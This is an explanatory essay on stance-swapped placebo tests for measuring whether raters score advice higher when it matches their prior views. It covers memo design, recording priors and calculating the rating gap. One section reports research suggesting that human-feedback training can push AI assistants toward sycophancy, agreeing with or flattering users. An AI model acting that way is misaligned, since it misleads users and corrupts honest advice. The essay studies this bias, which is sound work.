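# Stance-swapped identical advice as a placebo test for rater bias

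## What the test is and why raters of advice need it

A stance-swapped placebo test measures whether, and by how much, raters (the people who score advice) favor advice they already agree with. A researcher writes two versions of one piece of advice, with the same reasoning and evidence but opposite conclusions, and raters then score the versions. If they judge only the reasoning, their scores should not depend on whether a version supports what they already believed.

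For much advice, a rater's judgement is the best available measure of quality. A government that restricts an export can't observe what would have happened if it had allowed the sale, so if the foreign buyer builds up its own industry anyway, nobody can tell whether the restriction slowed or hastened that effort. The results of strategic advice may also take ten years to appear, and by then other events will have affected them. A bad outcome is weak evidence of bad advice by itself, because sound advice sometimes fails through bad luck.

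The Policy Project's *A guide for panels assessing policy advice papers* (2025) describes how New Zealand's central government scores advice by judgement. Every agency with policy funding must report each year on the quality of its advice, using a random sample of the papers it has delivered. A panel of three to five assessors usually compares each paper with seventeen elements of good advice, grouped under context, analysis, advice and action, and then agrees on a score out of 5. A 3 means that the paper could support a decision despite some shortfalls, and a 4 means that it provides a solid basis for one. The scores don't depend on whether the advice proved right. The Policy Project recommends that panel members abstain from scoring papers they helped to develop, which addresses loyalty to their own work. The rule doesn't cover assessors who had no part in a paper but hold strong views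 on its subject, such as someone who has opposed export controls for twenty years and is scoring a paper about them.

People draw conclusions from such scores. Yeabsley (2025), a former public servant, found little sign of sustained improvement in average scores from two batches of assessments over sixteen years. He may well be right. But if assessors reward agreement, a change in the panels' opinions can also move the average even if the papers stay the same, or hide an improvement in them.

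### One memo with two conclusions

Suppose a ministry must decide whether a domestic firm may sell a class of machine tool abroad, and its aim is to keep the buyer's industry from catching up. An adviser writes this (invented) memo:

> We compared twenty past decisions on exports of this kind, in which ministers permitted ten sales and blocked ten. Five years later, the buyers' own industries had advanced further where ministers had permitted the sale. The sample is small, and the two groups of buyers differ in other ways. On balance, we advise ministers to restrict this export.

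In the second version, the buyer's industry had advanced further after the *blocked* sales, and the advice is to *permit* the export. These are the only two differences between the texts, which together form a swapped pair. Both rest on twenty cases and the same five-year comparison, and both state the same weaknesses in the same words. Either finding is believable, since a sale can hand over know-how and a ban can push a buyer to develop its own. A rater who thinks twenty cases are too few to support one recommendation should think they are too few to support the other.

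Before the raters see the memo, the researcher asks each of them what they think about the export and how firmly they hold that view. The answer is the rater's prior. For a rater who leaned towards restriction, the restrict version is congenial and the permit version is uncongenial. The reverse is true for a rater who leaned towards permitting the export. Whether a version is congenial therefore depends on the rater as well as the text.

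The rating gap, G, is how much higher a version scores when it is congenial than when it is uncongenial, averaged over both sides. The example below calculates G from made-up average scores out of 5.

| | Raters who favoured restriction | Raters who favoured the sale | Congenial minus uncongenial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict version | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Permit version | 3.2 | 3.8 | 0.6 |

G is the average of 1.0 and 0.6, or 0.8 points, on a scale where one point separates "acceptable" from "good". If the raters who favoured restriction are more generous markers overall, their generosity would widen the difference in the first row and narrow the one in the second by the same amount, so averaging the two cancels its effect on G.

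The gap is meant to measure the agreement effect, the tendency to judge evidence or reasoning as better when its conclusion matches one's prior. Koehler (1993) uses the term in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, and found the effect among advanced graduate students in the sciences and among practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. In the student experiment, the size of the effect depended on how strongly the students held their beliefs, so a prior has to include strength as well as direction. Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found the same pattern in citizens' judgements of arguments about gun control and affirmative action, and called it the prior attitude effect. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, describes experiments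 on everyday political arguments in which agreement moved quality ratings about three times as much as the quality of the argument did.

The term does not specify the cause. A rater may be protecting a favourite opinion, or may suspect that a finding came from a faulty comparison because it conflicts with everything else they know.

### Why it counts as a placebo test

Social scientists borrowed the word "placebo" from drug trials, where it means an inert treatment, to name a check on their own methods. In *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe define a placebo test as a search for an association that should be absent if a study's assumptions hold but might be present if they fail. They wrote for observational research, where the researcher has not assigned the treatment, and one of their main examples concerns Russian television in Ukraine. Peisakhin and Rozenas had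 found that election precincts with a stronger signal for Russian news gave more votes to pro-Russian parties. The broadcasts may have persuaded viewers, or the signal may have been better in places that already leaned towards Russia. To check, they repeated the analysis with the signal for Russian sports channels. Sport should not change votes, but if reception was simply better in pro-Russian places, the sports signal would probably have been better there too. Precincts with better sports reception were no more pro-Russian.

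The algebra behind this is short. Any estimate of an effect is a sum,

estimate = δ + b + ε,

where δ is the true effect, b is bias and ε is sampling error. In the main analysis nobody can separate δ from b by looking at the estimate. The placebo analysis changes one component of the study (the outcome, the treatment or the population) so that δ becomes zero. Whatever remains beyond chance is then bias. For this to reveal anything about the main analysis, the two must resemble each other closely enough that a bias in the first also turns up in the second.

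Both conditions carry over to advice. The main analysis is the ordinary use of scores, in which one memo receives a 4, another a 3, and somebody concludes that the first is better reasoned. Some of that difference may come from the raters' agreement with the first memo. In a swapped pair, the researcher keeps the reasoning the same and changes only the direction of the conclusion, which is the inert ingredient. The effect of agreement then can't be mistaken for a difference in reasoning.

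Swapping the stance is inert only with respect to the quality of the reasoning. The memo's direction matters most to the minister, and a rater asked "should we do this?" ought to answer differently for the two versions. The test must therefore ask how well the memo argues, separately from whether the rater would follow it. The test must also resemble the raters' usual task, which is just as easy to neglect. If a panel of senior officials normally scores ten-page briefings against seventeen elements, a gap in scores among students who read one paragraph and click on a scale is weak evidence about the panel.

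Eggers and colleagues also explain how much a result should change anyone's opinion. Let p₀ be the probability that the test detects a gap when raters have no agreement effect, and p₁ the probability when they do. The test is informative only if p₁ is larger than p₀. By Bayes' rule, detecting a gap multiplies the odds that the raters are free of the effect by p₀/p₁, and detecting no gap multiplies those odds by (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁). If p₀ is 0.05, the usual threshold, then in a large test with p₁ = 0.8, detecting a gap divides the odds by 16, while detecting no gap multiplies them by 4.75. In a small test with p₁ = 0.2, detecting no gap multiplies them by only about 1.2.

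That asymmetry matters in practice because an organisation that tests its own raters will usually hope for a clean result. Eggers and colleagues warn that researchers often present a null result as validation even when the test had little power to find a problem, and they recommend registering the test in advance. Their advice seems sound for rating panels too.

Survey researchers also use "placebo" for a passage that a control group reads so that both groups have read something (Porter and Velez, 2021, *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*). In one questionnaire by Porter and Velez, some respondents saw an argument against forgiving student loans, and another group saw a placebo passage instead. In a swapped pair, however, both versions are real advice, and the placebo is the comparison between them.

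The test draws on older designs. Vignette experiments describe a short case and vary a detail of it. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* covers conjoint experiments, in which respondents choose between profiles that vary in several attributes. The idea of holding everything else fixed comes from counterfactual swaps, which change one feature of a text and compare the responses.

### Agreement in the ratings that train AI

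The makers of AI assistants use raters on a far larger scale than any ministry does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the assistant could learn to agree with its users, which researchers call sycophancy.

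In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found an early sign that raters favour answers that match the user's views. They had a language model label 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a regression to predict which answer people had preferred, and it was right on 71.3 per cent of held-out pairs. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always first. More truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred. No single feature shifted the probability of preference by more than about 6 percentage points.

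The finding led to the simple explanation that assistants flatter because raters like flattery, which *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) still gives in that form. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in a newer re-examination, *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model grade how far each answer in three preference datasets went along with the user, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The same model judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement, and its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the majority human label on 275 of 299 items. The margins below are the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

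| Dataset | Who chose | Equally agreeable | Margin overall | Valid factual claims | Contested moral or interpersonal claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the user's role | 39.6% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open platform | 51.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 69.8% | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

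In all three datasets, the most common outcome was that the two answers agreed with the user equally. Where there was a margin in favour of agreement, much of it came from cases such as valid factual claims, where agreeing was right. The pressure towards unwarranted agreement was limited to some settings, but it was sometimes strong. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena's users favoured validation by 23.4 points, whereas Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. The effect of stakes also varied. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the pressure depends on who is choosing, on what examples, and under what instructions, and the evidence supports this better than it supports the simple account.

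It does not settle much about advice, though. Policy questions are mostly among the contested claims, where a positive margin is hard to interpret because there is no answer key to show when agreement was deserved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring does not extend to advice or to questions of taste and values, where no reference is available. A swapped pair avoids this problem because the two versions only need to be equally well reasoned, and nobody has to know which one is right.

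A second difference is that the placebo test measures agreement with the *rater's* own prior, whereas Sharma and colleagues and Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured agreement with the *user*, whose views they inferred from the conversation. Neither analysis recorded the rater's prior. The two kinds of agreement can coincide when people judge answers to their own questions, and *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites work in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. They can differ when someone else does the scoring. Suppose a minister tells an assistant that she favours restricting the export, and the assistant writes the restrict memo. One rater shares her opinion and gives the memo a 4; another favours the sale and gives it a 3. The assistant agreed with its user equally in both cases, so agreement with the user cannot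 explain the one-point difference.

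## Writing two versions that differ only in their conclusion

An editor could make a second version of the export memo by changing one word, so that its advice is to permit the sale. The evidence would still be that buyers advanced further where ministers had permitted the sale, and the ministry's aim would still be to hold the buyer back. The evidence would then count against the advice, so a rater would be right to give the memo a low score.

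In most policy reasoning, it is hard to swap only the conclusion, because the evidence usually favours one option and advisers usually recommend it. To reverse the recommendation and still have a sensible memo, a writer has to change something else as well. The five main ways to do this differ in what changes.

### Reversing the finding

The most direct method is to keep a study's design and reverse its result, as researchers have done to test how journal reviewers treat manuscripts. In the export memo, for example, the writer starts with the restrict version, changes the recommendation, finds the sentence that no longer supports it, and changes as little of that sentence as possible. The words in bold belong to the restrict version, and the bold words in brackets replace them in the permit version.

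> We compared ten past decisions to permit exports of this kind with ten decisions to block them. Five years later, the buyers' own industries had advanced further where ministers had **permitted** [**blocked**] the sale. The sample is small, and the two groups of buyers differ in other ways. On balance, we advise ministers to **restrict** [**permit**] this export.

Only two of the fifty-eight words differ between the versions, but the shared sentences need just as much thought. The memo has ten sales of each kind so that the two groups are the same size. If it had fourteen of one kind and six of the other, the group that advanced further would be large in one version and small in the other, and some raters would trust the larger group more.

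The stated weaknesses also have to damage both findings equally. Suppose the memo admitted that ministers tended to block sales to the buyers who were already advancing fastest. In the permit version, this would explain the finding away, because the blocked buyers would have pulled ahead anyway. In the restrict version, it would strengthen the finding, because the buyers who were allowed to purchase overtook them despite a slower start. A vaguer admission, such as "The two groups of buyers differ in other ways", avoids this problem because it doesn't favor either version.

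Longer advice is harder to swap. Most advisers would explain their finding, so the restrict version would need "a sale hands over know-how" where the permit version needs "a ban pushes the buyer to develop its own". Those are separate claims about how industries grow, and a rater could find one more convincing without caring about the export. A ten-page briefing might contain thirty such sentences. A language model could write the swapped version, but it may change the tone or the amount of detail along with the stance.

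### Exchanging the labels on a table

A table lets a writer reverse a finding while keeping every number. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave tables of this kind to 1,111 American adults. Some participants read that a city government was considering a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and that researchers had compared cities with and without such a ban. They had to decide whether the cities with a ban were more likely to see crime fall or rise. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* prints the numbers:

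| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime increased in 223 of 298 cities with a ban (75 per cent) and in 107 of 128 cities without one (84 per cent), so the cities with a ban did better. Other participants saw the same numbers with the two column headings exchanged, which made the cities with a ban do worse. The arithmetic is equally hard in both versions, and a hurried reader who compares 223 with the other 75 cities with a ban, or with 107, gets the wrong answer in both.

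Only 41 per cent of participants answered correctly. When the same numbers described a skin cream, Democrats and Republicans did about equally well. When they described a gun ban, people did better if the right answer suited their politics. The difference was about 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy (skill with numbers and the habit of using it) and about 45 among those with high numeracy. Kahan and colleagues proposed that skilled readers check a first impression mainly when it is unwelcome. This explanation became known as motivated numeracy.

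Later experiments have mostly reproduced the gap, but not the larger gap among numerate people. The most demanding test was *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), which used the original numbers, five political topics, a preregistered analysis and a probability sample twice the size of the original. Numeracy made people more accurate whichever answer was right, but the gap stayed the same size. *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* (Baker, Patel and colleagues, 2020) had already found this with tables of varying difficulty, and *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) found it again in Britain with a table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. Only *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) found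 no partisan gap.

| Experiment | Participants | Topics | More accurate when the answer suited their politics? | Larger gap with high numeracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 | Handgun ban | Yes, by about 25 to 45 points | Yes |
| Baker and colleagues | 1,202 | Guns, Obamacare, welfare, climate | Yes | No |
| Maguire and colleagues | 1,500 | Masks, lockdowns, vaccine, hydroxychloroquine | No | No |
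| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 | Guns, health care, immigration, police, tax | Yes, by 9.3 points | No |
| Gustafsson and colleagues, first experiment | 974 | Muslim prayer rooms | Yes | No |

People have also disagreed about what counts as a replication. When Ballarini and Sloman reported in 2017 that they had failed to reproduce the effect, a guest blogger for the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's research group, questioned whether their experiment, which mainly tested a debiasing strategy, was a convincing replication. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) say they reproduced motivated numeracy among 746 Western Europeans, though without extra polarization among the more numerate. Stagnaro and colleagues list the same study as a failure to replicate. The two descriptions are compatible if Connor and colleagues use "motivated numeracy"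 to mean the gap, while Stagnaro and colleagues use it to mean the gap's growth with numeracy.

Maguire and colleagues' most useful result for anyone writing a swapped pair comes from a table they meant to be uncontroversial, which compared how often COVID-19 and influenza patients had a dry cough. Averaged over both sets of headings, 86 per cent of participants read the table as showing that a dry cough was more common with COVID-19, which is what most people expected in October 2020. Swapping the headings kept the numbers the same but made one version hard to believe. This is an extreme case of a version effect, in which one version of a pair does better with everyone, whatever their prior beliefs.

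The evidence on difficulty is mixed. Baker and colleagues found the gap in easy tables as well as hard ones, but they reported a mistake in choosing the numbers that often let the shortcuts give the right answer. When Gustafsson and colleagues showed people the same table twice, an explanation of the arithmetic reduced the gap only slightly the second time. In another experiment, printing percentages in the table reduced it substantially. Some of the gap may therefore come from people who give up on the arithmetic and answer from what they already believe. A memo can avoid this problem by stating its comparison outright, as "advanced further" does.

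These experiments scored answers as right or wrong, so their gaps are differences in accuracy, not points on a rating scale. They do suggest recording what people believe about the policy's effect as well as their party. When Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for what participants had believed about that effect, a match with their politics still added 8 points to accuracy, and a match with their belief added another 6.

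### Matching the logical form

A syllogism's validity depends on its form, which anyone can check, so two syllogisms can be equally valid even if they reach opposite political conclusions. In *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues gave 924 visitors to a psychology website sixteen political syllogisms. Half were valid, and half had conclusions that liberals tend to favour. One argued that all dangerous drugs should be illegal, that marijuana is a dangerous drug, and that marijuana should therefore be illegal. The researchers told participants to assume the premises were true and judge only whether the conclusion followed.

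Participants judged 73 per cent of the syllogisms correctly. They were too lenient with faulty arguments for their own political side and too strict with valid arguments for the other. Each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point political scale multiplied the odds of accepting a conservative conclusion, relative to a liberal one, by about 1.5.

Two arguments can share a logical form and still differ in topic and premises. Gampa and colleagues balanced their set of arguments as a whole rather than writing opposite versions of each one, so a liberal conclusion might concern abortion and a conservative one taxes. In their second study, people rated syllogisms about capital punishment almost a full point lower than ones about affirmative action, on a scale from −3 to 3, even after the analysis accounted for logical form and political direction.

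Reversing a syllogism can also accidentally change whether it is valid. In one example that Gampa and colleagues print, a judge believes that anyone may end the life of a living thing that is not a person. She also believes that a fetus is a person, and concludes that nobody may end its life. This doesn't follow, because her first belief covers only things that are not persons. If a writer reverses only her second belief and her conclusion, the argument becomes valid: a fetus is not a person, so anyone may end its life. To give the other side an equally faulty argument, the writer must also change the first premise. The argument would then be that nobody may end the life of a living thing that is a person, that a fetus is not a person, and that anyone may therefore end its life. Policy advice seldom states its premises this plainly, so the same accident would be harder to notice.

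### Giving reasons for both options

Another method leaves the evidence undecided and changes only the recommendation. The introduction to Kahan and colleagues' gun problem could serve as the start of such a memo. It said that a ban might reduce crime because fewer people would carry weapons, or increase it because law-abiding citizens would find it harder to defend themselves. The export memo could do the same:

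> A sale would hand over know-how that the buyer lacks. A ban would give the buyer a reason to develop its own. We cannot tell which effect is larger. On balance, we advise ministers to **restrict** [**permit**] this export.

The two versions differ by only one word, a closer match than any other method can achieve, but the reasons no longer lead to the recommendation. A careful rater would mark both versions down for the missing step, and the scores might then bunch at the bottom of the scale, leaving little room for a gap between them. A rater who agrees with the advice can fill in the missing step from memory, while one who disagrees sees only an unsupported conclusion. The gap could therefore be larger or smaller than it would be for ordinary advice.

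The order of the reasons also matters because the last one is closer to the recommendation. Half the copies of each version should reverse the order. The method suits close questions, where a real adviser might write such a memo.

### Crossing recommendations with reasons

The last method starts with two recommendations and two sets of reasons, and argues for each recommendation from each set. This produces four texts, so a researcher can compare opposite recommendations with the same kind of reason, or different reasons for the same recommendation. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, built advice this way for everyday dilemmas. In one of them, somebody must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. In outline, the four replies were:

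| | Reasons from caring for others | Reasons from personal success |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the party | Being there honours the friendship | Going shows that you can handle pressure |
| Stay home and prepare | You would be too worn out to be good company | The presentation is a test of your competence |

Few dilemmas allow two versions of a reply that differ only in their conclusion. Park and colleagues began with 200 dilemmas from an existing benchmark and had two language models identify the values in conflict. They kept a dilemma only if both models named the same two values, from opposite ends of one dimension in a standard theory of values. Both models also had to rate the fit as high and judge the dilemma to be an everyday one on which reasonable people could differ. Eighteen dilemmas met these criteria. A model then wrote the four replies to each, of 35 to 50 words, and a second model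 checked that each reply made clear what it recommended and why.

Next, human annotators who did not know the intended labels had to identify both the recommendation and the value behind it at least 85 per cent of the time. Annotators who shared the value and those who didn't could differ by no more than five percentage points in how often they identified it. This second rule is the more unusual, and it can be applied to any swapped pair. If supporters of a position understand the text better than opponents do, a later gap in ratings may reflect only that difference in understanding.

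Overall, the annotators identified 98 per cent of the recommendations and recognised the value in 88 per cent of the replies that used it to argue for the less obvious option. There was little evidence about any single reply, though, because 42 people made 408 judgements of 80 replies, or about five per reply. With five judgements, a reply reaches 85 per cent only if all five are correct. Among two or three like-minded annotators, one mistake changes the rate by a half or a third.

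The annotators also had trouble telling the reasons apart. When two replies recommended the same thing, the annotators rated the difference between the reasons at 3.02 out of 5 on average. The model that checked the pairs earlier had given every pair in the final set at least a 4.

The main study used eight dilemmas. Its 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, first answered a questionnaire about their values. For each dilemma, Park and colleagues treated the option favoured by a participant's stronger value as that participant's own decision. Three chatbot advisers then replied. One agreed with the participant on both the decision and the reasons, one on the decision only, and one on the reasons only. Participants said which adviser they would want to ask if they faced a similar choice.

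People most often picked the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision, in 40 per cent of choices. They picked the adviser that agreed on both in 31 per cent, and the one that agreed only on the decision in 29 per cent. The first two advisers argued from the same value and differed in what they recommended. If people simply favoured advice that agreed with them, they should have picked the second adviser more often than the first, but they picked it 8.3 points less often (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 13.7).

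That result is evidence against the simplest account of agreement, but it is weaker evidence about ratings of quality, because Park and colleagues measured which adviser people would choose to ask. Someone who already knows the case for going to the party may want to hear the case for staying at home, but still think it is the weaker argument. The preference also faded when participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing what the advisers would say, and the balance between the same two advisers moved 12.9 points towards the one that agreed on both counts.

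The design leaves room for other explanations. Park and colleagues did not ask participants what they would actually do, so some of the "opposite" advice may have matched their real decision. Also, 107 of the 121 participants put fairness and care for others above success and power, so in four of the eight dilemmas most of them saw the same reply from the dissenting adviser. If those replies were more appealing for another reason, for instance because they made a kind-hearted case for taking the better-paid job, participants would appear to prefer disagreement. Park and colleagues report that the preference was indeed stronger in those four dilemmas.

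Crossing also holds less constant than the word suggests, because the two replies that argue from friendship share a value but almost no sentences. A fourth reply paired the opposite decision with the other value's reasons, but participants never saw it, so the study cannot show whether the effect of the recommendation depends on the reasons given for it. A placebo test that used this method would need to show all four replies and have raters judge how well each one argues.

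### Accepting a pair

A pair should pass the following checks before any rater sees it. The checkers should resemble the raters but take no part in the test. The limits of 85 per cent and five points come from Park and colleagues, and the rest is a matter of judgement.

1. Mark every word that differs between the versions, and undo any change that the conclusion doesn't need.
2. Show each version to people who haven't seen the other, and ask them what it recommends and why. At least 85 per cent should get both right, with no more than five points between those who favour the recommendation and those who oppose it. With twenty readers on each side, one mistake moves a side's rate by five points, so twenty is about the minimum.
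3. Ask the same people whether the recommendation follows from the evidence in front of them. A version that contradicts itself will score badly for a good reason.
4. Work out what each stated weakness does to each finding. Rewrite any weakness that damages one and helps the other.
5. Describe the study without its result to people who have read neither version, and ask which result they would expect. If nearly all of them expect the same one, as with the dry cough, choose another question.
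6. If the two versions express their reasons in different words, have people compare them side by side and say whether the reasons are equally strong. A language model's approval isn't enough.
7. Check that the pool of raters contains enough people on both sides. If nine in ten lean the same way, the gap will depend heavily on the few who don't, and another question may divide them more evenly.

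## Assigning the versions to raters and calculating the gap

The restrict memo matches some raters' prior views and conflicts with others', so every calculation depends on how well the researcher has recorded those views.

### Recording the prior

A rater's party or general outlook is a poor guide. Someone who usually favours free trade may still want to keep this class of machine tool at home, so the researcher should ask about each decision separately. For the export, the question might be:

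> Should ministers permit or restrict this export? Please answer from 1 (I am sure they should permit it) to 7 (I am sure they should restrict it).

A rater's answer shows the direction of their prior by which side of the midpoint it falls on, and the strength by how far it is from the midpoint. Researchers can add a second question about what the rater expects a ban to do to the buyer's industry, since someone may support a ban without expecting it to slow the buyer down. Raters who answer 4 have no congenial version, so the rating gap excludes them, but they are worth keeping because their scores help measure the version effect.

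The researcher has to ask for the rater's own opinion before the rater sees the advice. Taber and Lodge (2006) found that people who read balanced arguments about gun control or affirmative action ended up with stronger attitudes, especially if they already felt strongly. An opinion recorded after the rater reads the advice is therefore partly a product of that advice, which can create a spurious gap.

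Suppose 100 raters read the permit version, 50 from each side, and agreeing with the memo has no effect on their scores. On each side, 25 raters give it a 5 and 25 give it a 4. The memo then persuades ten of the restrict-side raters who gave it a 5 to switch to the permit side. If the researcher asks for opinions only after this, the permit side has 60 members with an average score of 4.58, and the restrict side has 40 members with an average of 4.38. If the restrict version has the same effect on another 100 raters, the researcher will find a gap of 0.2 points even though no rater scored a memo higher for agreeing with them.

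Asking beforehand has a drawback too. Someone who has just said that ministers should restrict the export may read the permit memo as a challenge to that answer, which could make the gap larger than in ordinary scoring, where raters aren't asked their views. The best remedy is probably to ask in a separate session a week or two earlier, with the export question hidden among questions on other subjects. Some raters will drop out in between and a few will change their minds. If 5 per cent on each side have switched by the second session, a true gap of 0.7 shrinks to 0.63, which is an acceptable loss. If raters will do only one session, the opinion questions should come first, with unrelated work between them and the memos.

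### Asking about quality

A single overall mark would mix the quality of the memo with the rater's willingness to follow it. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto had respondents rate imaginary immigrants from 1 to 7, where 7 meant that the United States should definitely admit the person. That scale suits a study of what people want, but on a memo it would record the rater's opinion of the export.

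A better questionnaire has separate items, each on a scale from 1 to 7:

1. Leaving aside whether you agree with the recommendation, how well does the reasoning support it?
2. How good is the evidence for the question the memo tries to answer?
3. How far do you agree with the recommendation?
4. If the decision were yours, how likely would you be to follow this advice?

The first two questions supply the scores for the rating gap. They should be analyzed separately, because a rater may accept that the advice follows from the twenty cases and still object to the cases themselves. The other two let raters express disagreement elsewhere, so raters have less reason to express it through the quality scores. This only helps if raters know about those two questions when they give the scores, so all four should appear on the same page.

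The agreement item also helps check whether raters have read the memo. Restrict-minded raters should agree far more with the restrict version than with the permit version. If they agree equally with both, they have probably missed the recommendation, and their equal quality scores are weak evidence that they are unbiased. EGAP warns that some survey respondents put little effort into understanding the questions, and advises keeping the material short and simple. Careless reading is a problem in a placebo test because raters who skim will score both versions alike, which is the result the organisation hopes to see.

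Any check used to exclude raters should come before the memo. Opponents may misread the memo more often than supporters do, perhaps because they stopped at the first sentence they disliked, so discarding everyone who misreports the recommendation could leave groups that are no longer comparable.

### One version for each rater

In the simplest assignment, borrowed from vignette experiments, each rater reads only one version from each pair. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand call experiments with swapped conclusions "Outcome Switching".

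With a dozen questions and known priors, the researcher sorts the raters by their side on the first question, then randomly gives half of each side one version and half the other. The researcher repeats this for each later question, sorting the raters again because some will be on a different side. A little extra bookkeeping ensures that every rater gets about six congenial versions and six uncongenial ones. A generous rater raises both sets of scores equally, so generosity cancels out when the two sets are compared within each rater, even though nobody reads the same memo twice. Shuffling the order of the questions spreads the effects of fatigue over both kinds of version.

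### Showing a rater both versions

Having each rater score both versions of the same memo gives a more precise comparison. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of this approach. They repeated six earlier experiments with 13,163 American adults from three survey panels. For each person, they randomly chose two experiments to use a single measurement and four to use two. In three of the six, people measured twice answered both wordings of a question, such as one about spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor".

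Measuring people twice cut the standard error by a median of 49 per cent. It also shrank the effects by 20 per cent on average (95 per cent confidence interval 11.5 to 28.5), with 16 of the 18 estimates getting smaller. For the experiments with two wordings, the average shrinkage was 15 per cent, which could have been chance, and the gain in precision was larger. In the probability sample, people favoured "assistance to the poor" over "welfare" by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they saw only one wording, but by 0.16 when they saw both.

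Jordan and colleagues conclude that the precision gained by showing each rater both versions is usually worth the bias. Let G be the true gap and s the standard error with one version per rater, and suppose that showing both versions halves the standard error but shrinks the measured gap by a fifth. The typical error is then √((0.2G)² + (0.5s)²), which is smaller than s as long as G is less than about 4.3 times s. Showing both versions therefore helps a small study of a small gap but hurts a large study of a large one, where the remaining error is mostly bias, which more raters won't reduce.

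However, swapped pairs are a harder case than survey questions. The two export memos share all but two of their words, so a rater who sees both will know what the test is about and may give them equal scores to look fair. Jordan and colleagues found that effects shrank by 54 per cent among people who correctly reported whether their opinion had changed during the survey, compared with 2 per cent among the rest. They treat this as suggestive only, since people reported the change after the treatment. But it suggests that awareness shrinks effects, so the shrinkage for swapped memos could be well above a fifth.

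Giving each rater only one version is therefore safer for the main result. If raters are scarce, they can score the second version some weeks later, and the researcher can calculate the gap from first scores alone and then from both. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend a similar comparison of first and later tasks whenever earlier material might influence later answers.

### The formula

Let capital letters stand for the raters' side (R for restrict-minded, P for permit-minded) and small letters for the version, so that ȳ(R, p) is the average score that restrict-minded raters give the permit version. The rating gap is

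G = ½ [ (ȳ(R, r) − ȳ(R, p)) + (ȳ(P, p) − ȳ(P, r)) ].

Each bracket takes one side of the debate and subtracts its score for the other side's version from its score for its own. Here is an invented example on a seven-point scale:

| | Restrict-minded raters | Permit-minded raters |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict version | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Permit version | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Own side's version minus the other | 1.0 | 0.4 |

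G is half of 1.0 + 0.4, or 0.7 points. The first example compared the two groups' scores for each version. That method gives the same answer here, (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.7, because both methods add the same two averages and subtract the same other two. Subtracting within each side has the advantage of comparing groups that the researcher formed at random.

To see what happens to a version effect, suppose that the restrict version scores V points higher with everyone, perhaps because its finding sounds more familiar. Let A(R) and A(P) be the agreement effects on the two sides. Then

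restrict-minded raters: own minus other = A(R) + V

permit-minded raters: own minus other = A(P) − V

and the average is ½ [A(R) + A(P)]. V has dropped out. Half the *difference* between the two lines gives the version effect, provided that both sides are equally prone to agreement. In the example, it is ½ (1.0 − 0.4) = 0.3 points in favour of the restrict version. A researcher who had tested only restrict-minded raters would have reported a gap of 1.0, and one who had tested only their opponents would have reported 0.4.

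The proviso about equal proneness matters because the same four averages would arise if the versions were equally appealing (V = 0) and restrict-minded raters had the stronger agreement effect, 1.0 against 0.4. G is 0.7 in both cases. The undecided raters' scores can help distinguish them. If these raters also score the restrict version about 0.3 higher, a version effect becomes the more likely explanation.

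G also doesn't show whether raters are too kind to their own side or too harsh on the other. EGAP describes a study by Nicholson that could separate the two for party loyalty. Respondents judged an immigration proposal backed by Barack Obama, by John McCain, or by no named person, with the last group as the baseline. A memo could similarly have a third version that reported no difference between past permits and bans and made no recommendation. This baseline would be rough, because some raters think less of any study that finds no effect.

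### What the randomisation covers

The researcher randomly assigns which version each rater reads, but not whether the rater favours restriction. Raters who favour restriction may more often work in a security ministry, have longer careers, or know of a past sale that went badly, and any of these could explain why they find the permit memo weak.

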